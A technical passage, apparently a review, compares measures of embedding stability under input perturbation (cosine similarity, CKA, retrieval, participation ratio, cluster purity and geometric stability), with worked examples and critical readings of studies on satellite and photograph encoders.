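where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from two tables of dot products. If K lists the dot products between all pairs of centred clean embeddings and K′ does so for the perturbed ones, then

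CKA(X, X′) = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two tables of pairwise similarities, one for each set of embeddings, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It stays at 1 if a perturbation rotates all embeddings together, multiplies them by the same factor or adds the same vector to each.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval tests whether a perturbed embedding still identifies its own input. Each perturbed embedding serves as a query against all n clean ones, and the score is the share of queries whose closest match is the right one:

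top-1 retrieval = (number of inputs i for which cos(e′ᵢ, eⱼ) is highest at j = i) / n.

Suppose two cat photographs have the embeddings (2, 1) and (2, −1), two dog photographs have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and a readout predicts "cat" when the first coordinate is positive. A perturbation rotates every embedding by 90°, sending (a, b) to (−b, a). The dot product of each photograph's old and new embeddings is −ab + ab = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. The cosines are also 0 in 768 dimensions if the coordinates are split into 384 fixed pairs and each pair is rotated by 90°. The rotation preserves the dot products among the embeddings, so CKA between the old and new sets is 1. But the first coordinates are now −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the frozen readout gets one cat and one dog wrong. A new readout that predicted "cat" when the second coordinate is positive would make no errors.

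In a strongly anisotropic encoder, a perturbation can change which inputs are nearest neighbours even when each input's original and perturbed embeddings have a cosine similarity close to 1. Suppose four inputs have the embeddings (10, 1), (10, 0.8), (10, −0.8) and (10, −1), and a perturbation swaps the middle two. Every cosine similarity is still at least 0.987, but each input has a new nearest neighbour within the set. A readout that uses the sign of the second coordinate gets the two swapped inputs wrong.

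| Perturbation | Cosine with clean embedding | CKA | Top-1 retrieval | Readout accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate all four photographs by 90° | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Add (0, 6) to all four photographs | 0.30 on average | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Swap the middle two inputs | 0.987 or higher | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two sets of embeddings agree, averaged over many possible tasks. CKA is therefore a better guide to what new readouts could learn than to how an existing one will perform. When the encoder and readout are both fixed, a high CKA is only weak evidence that the readout will still perform well on perturbed inputs.

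Cosine and CKA often fall together, and a uniform rotation is an extreme case of disagreement between them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports both because embeddings might rotate, but the two measures showed similar patterns across layers in its experiments. The paper compares differently trained models, so it does not show how often the measures disagree when the input changes. A shift common to all inputs is a more realistic source of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that such a shift, which would not affect CKA, accounted for much of the fall in cosine for noisy photographs.

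### Retrieval as a check on cosine

Heydari and colleagues added retrieval to their tests of text encoders because cosine similarities from different encoders are hard to compare. They altered 3,000 sentences and used each altered version to search for its original among all 3,000 clean sentences. Their method, CDAE, is a small network that converts BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings to 128 dimensions. They compared it with plain BERT and SimCSE, an encoder trained to compare sentences. The table gives results with 90% of the content words altered.

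| Encoder | Cosine, synonyms | Retrieval, synonyms | Cosine, masking | Retrieval, masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.79 | 46% | 0.52 | 16% or less |
| SimCSE | 0.81 | 84% | 0.71 | 16% |
| CDAE | 0.85 | 91% | 0.77 | 66% |

When synonyms replace words in a sentence, the cosines of BERT and SimCSE differ by only 0.02, but SimCSE finds the original sentence nearly twice as often. This is probably because unrelated sentences have high cosines in BERT, so many of them score almost as high as the original.

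Two perturbations can produce nearly the same average cosine but different retrieval scores, even within one encoder. When Heydari and colleagues deleted half of the content words, CDAE had an average cosine of 0.861 and retrieved 87.7% of the originals. When they replaced 80% of the content words with synonyms, the average cosine was 0.864, but CDAE retrieved 93.1%.

Cosine is more sensitive than retrieval to mild changes. Masking 30% of the content words instead of 10% lowered CDAE's cosine from 0.944 to 0.932, while retrieval stayed above 99.5%. A retrieval score changes only when another sentence starts to rank above the original, so it also depends on the rest of the collection. Adding more sentences makes the task harder, and retrieving a near-duplicate counts as an error even if a person would accept it.

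CDAE outperforms the other encoders partly because it was trained to place an altered sentence closer to its original than to other sentences, using the same three kinds of edit as the test. Heydari and colleagues did not test whether the more stable embeddings also improve a classifier or a search engine.

### How many dimensions carry the variance

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of embeddings effectively uses. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions, it is

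P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Four equal variances give P = 4, and a single nonzero variance gives P = 1. Large variances dominate P. If one direction has half of the variance and the rest is split equally among 100 others, P is only about 4.

The participation ratio depends on the inputs as well as the encoder. For the DINOv2 family, Raju reports values of 16 on satellite images from EuroSAT, 99 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 228 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A perturbation that lowers P has concentrated the variance in fewer directions. The ratio cannot identify these directions or show whether any particular embedding moved, because rotating all the embeddings leaves P unchanged.

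It also helps to explain two weaknesses of CKA. One is that the ordinary formula gives high scores to unrelated embeddings when there are few examples, because every embedding has a large dot product with itself in both tables. For two independent sets of normally distributed embeddings with the same participation ratio, the expected CKA is roughly

P / (P + n).

With P = 768 and 200 examples, CKA is 0.79 even though the two sets are unrelated, and with 10,000 examples it falls to 0.07. A corrected version, usually called debiased or unbiased CKA, removes this effect, so a study with few examples should state which version it used.

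CKA's other weakness, which remains even with unlimited examples, is that it weights each direction by its squared variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and ten others have a variance of 1, and a perturbation replaces the values along those ten with unrelated values of the same variance. CKA is still 0.999, but a readout that relies on the ten directions performs no better than chance.

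Raju shows the opposite case with artificial embeddings whose variances fall in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Removing the strongest direction lowers CKA from 1 to 0.27, because that direction holds about 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances. A readout that did not use that direction would be unaffected. Raju also cites work from 2023 in which CKA changed substantially without a corresponding change in the model's behaviour. CKA, whether high or low, therefore does not reliably indicate how a given readout will perform.

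### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy* tests these measures under corruption on 16 encoders. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images: Clay, Prithvi, DOFA, TerraMind, Panopticon, two sizes of OlmoEarth and a satellite version of DINOv3. Seven were trained on ordinary photographs: two ResNets, two vision transformers, Swin-Tiny, MobileNetV3 and a ConvNeXt network. The last encoder applies random filters and serves as a baseline, but the CKA analysis excludes it.

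The researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of clean images from four datasets and kept it fixed. They added clouds and their shadows, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five severities. At four layers, they recorded debiased CKA, the average cosine between each image's clean and corrupted embeddings, and the participation ratio. At the last of the four, they also correlated each image's L2 drift with the classifier's confidence and with whether its prediction was correct.

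| Measure | Satellite encoders | Photograph encoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA, average | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CKA, mildest severity | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CKA, highest severity | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Participation ratio, clean images | 13 | 31 |
| Rank correlation of drift with confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| High drift, high confidence and a wrong prediction | 14% of images | 6% of images |

Satellite encoders appear less affected by corruption when measured with CKA, but their classifiers became more overconfident. Under clouds of middle severity, the average calibration error was 0.40 with satellite encoders and 0.24 with photograph encoders, although the two groups had been about equal on clean images. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with higher CKA tended to have larger increases in calibration error. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 correlations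 were statistically significant.

CKA cannot establish that embeddings stayed still, as the paper's description of the measure makes clear. The researchers call the satellite encoders "rigid" and propose that corruption barely moves their embeddings, so the classifier receives no signal to lower its confidence. Under the heaviest clouds, Clay's CKA was above 0.8, but its calibration error was 0.73. If that error came from overconfidence, as it did in almost every model, accuracy was at most 27%, down from 85% on clean images. A fixed linear classifier can lose that much accuracy only if many embeddings have moved across its decision boundaries.

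The embeddings could move without lowering CKA if they all shifted by the same vector, or if they changed in directions with little variance. The second explanation is plausible for the satellite encoders because their participation ratio is low, so a few high-variance directions determine most of the CKA score. The low ratio may also account for part of the difference in CKA between the two groups.

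The average cosine for individual images would help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers computed it but published no values, so readers can't tell how far it differed from CKA. They also describe a noise floor for both measures, obtained by randomly splitting the clean test embeddings into halves. If this pairs each image with an unrelated one, the floor is the score to expect when the two sets of embeddings don't correspond. Publishing it would help readers judge whether a CKA of 0.40 is low for these encoders. The researchers report the participation ratio only for clean images, so it's unclear whether corruption concentrated the variance in fewer dimensions.

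The link between an image's drift and the classifier's confidence was weak in both groups. Even a correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks. For correctness, the paper reports the share of images that had above-median drift, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong prediction. This share does not show that drift causes or predicts errors, because half of all images have above-median drift by definition. If 28% of images were confidently wrong regardless of drift, the share would also be 14%. Testing whether drift predicts errors would also require the share of images that were confidently wrong with low drift.

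Panopticon does not fit the pattern. Its CKA was 0.79, but only 3% of its images were confident errors with high drift, the lowest share of any encoder. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the researchers only hypothesize that rigidity causes overconfidence.

### Classes that break into fragments

Relations between embeddings can also be examined by plotting them. *SeGo-WAM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot vision with t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. When the lighting changed, semantic features from the same task stayed close together in the plot, while features trained to reconstruct pixels shifted more. But apparent clusters in a t-SNE plot may be artefacts of the method's settings.

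Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, avoid this problem by finding clusters in the full space. They link every pair of images whose cosine distance is at most ε, and count the connected components, which are groups joined by chains of links. At ε = 0 each image is its own component, and as ε grows the components merge until only one is left. For n images, two scores compare the components with the true classes:

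purity = (sum over components of the number of images from the component's most common class) / n,

homogeneity = (sum over classes of the number of images in the class's largest fragment) / n.

Purity falls when a component mixes classes, and homogeneity falls when a class splits into several components. Athreya and Rosen applied both measures to a vision transformer, using 200 test images at a time from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results for the transformer's last layer.

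| Corruption and severity | Components | Homogeneity | Purity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8% |

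Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption breaks classes apart instead of mixing them. The loss of homogeneity shows that images of one class no longer form a single tight group. The high purity is weaker evidence that classes don't mix, because small components tend to be pure by construction, as the paper proves. With 128 components, the average component has fewer than two images, and a component with one image is always pure. The classifier also misclassified almost a third of the noisiest images, so many of them probably moved towards other classes.

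The choice of ε may add to the effect. Athreya and Rosen select the value that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. This score is 0.715 when every image is its own component and 0.37 when all images are in one component, so when classes overlap, the rule can select an ε that gives many small, pure components. The score under the strongest noise was 0.78, only slightly above 0.715. If they chose ε separately for each corruption, as they seem to have done, the rule helped to keep purity high.

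The number of components also depends on the sample. For clean images, it rose from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000. Across ten different samples of 200 clean images, it ranged from 18 to 52, so 128 is well outside ordinary variation but can be interpreted only in relation to the sample size.

Homogeneity follows accuracy closely when severities are combined, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the published figures for four corruptions at three severities. At the highest severity alone, the correlation is 0.4, though with only four corruptions. Both purity and the rule for choosing ε require labels, although Athreya and Rosen call the result an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage. A user with labels, clean or corrupted images and the classifier could measure accuracy directly. The fragments are more useful for identifying which classes have broken up and which images have become isolated.

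Each of these component counts describes either the clean set or the corrupted set alone. Rotating all the corrupted embeddings would not change the counts, purity or homogeneity, even if it caused many errors in a fixed readout.

### Agreement between halves of the coordinates

Raju proposes a measure called geometric stability, which needs only one set of embeddings. It divides the coordinates at random into two halves, A and B, and computes the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs from each half separately. If D_A and D_B are the two lists of distances, then

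geometric stability = average of ρ(D_A, D_B) over random splits,

where ρ is the rank correlation. Raju uses 30 splits. A value near 1 means that either half of the coordinates gives nearly the same ordering of distances, and a value near 0 means that the halves have little in common.

This measure tests whether one set of embeddings is consistent with itself when half of the coordinates are missing. Despite its name, it does not measure how embeddings move when the input is perturbed. An encoder could score 1 on clean images even if blurring them moved every embedding a long way.

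The result also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose every embedding in a set repeats its first two numbers, as in (3, 4, 3, 4). The first and second halves of the coordinates then give identical lists of distances. A rotation can move all the information into the first two coordinates, turning the example into (4.24, 5.66, 0, 0). The rotation preserves all lengths and dot products, so CKA between the two versions is 1, but the second half now contains only zeros. In one of Raju's demonstrations, rotating a set of embeddings onto its principal directions lowered geometric stability from 0.903 to almost 0 while CKA stayed at 1.

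Encoders such as CLIP are trained with cosine similarity, which stays the same when all embeddings are rotated together. Two versions of such an encoder could therefore make identical predictions but differ in geometric stability. This sensitivity to rotation is a drawback when comparing encoders in general, but not when someone plans to keep only some of the coordinates, for example to save storage, because it then matters which information each coordinate holds.

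Raju compared geometric stability with CKA in 2,463 configurations of encoders and transformations of their embeddings, covering images, language, audio, video, proteins, molecules and recordings of brain activity. When the embeddings were transformed, CKA measured their similarity to the originals, while geometric stability was computed from the transformed embeddings alone.

| Configurations | Number | Rank correlation of CKA and stability |
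| --- | --- | --- |
| Random projection, added noise and selection of coordinates | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Encoders without such transformations | 237 | +0.33 |
| Principal components only | 948 | −0.47 |

In the last row, CKA rises because keeping more principal components makes the embeddings more similar to the originals. But these components are uncorrelated and have very different variances, so two random halves of them tend to give different distances, which lowers geometric stability. With 300 components of image embeddings, CKA was 0.972, while geometric stability was −0.136, down from 0.732 before the change of axes. An overall correlation for all 2,463 configurations would mean little, since it would depend on how many of each kind Raju included.

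In a separate test, Raju trained linear readouts on random halves of the coordinates of embeddings from 170 vision models on six datasets. On five of the datasets, models with higher geometric stability had readouts whose accuracy varied less from one half to another, after adjustment for how well the embeddings suited the task. A model with low stability can still have good embeddings. DINOv2 was in the lowest quarter for stability on five datasets but among the best models for transfer to new tasks on several of them.

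Raju also tested directly whether stability on clean images predicts robustness to corruption, using the same 170 models and 19 corruptions at the highest severity. The measure of robustness was the fall in LogME, a label-based estimate of how well a linear readout would perform. If stability protected against corruption, LogME should have fallen less in more stable models. After adjustment for performance on clean images, the correlation between stability and the fall in LogME was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, which does not support that prediction.

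The same kind of calculation can measure a perturbation's effect if one list of distances comes from the clean inputs and the other from the perturbed inputs, with all coordinates included in both. This is representational similarity analysis, an older method that researchers also use to compare neural networks with brains. Like CKA, it detects changes in the relations among inputs but gives a perfect score when all embeddings rotate together.
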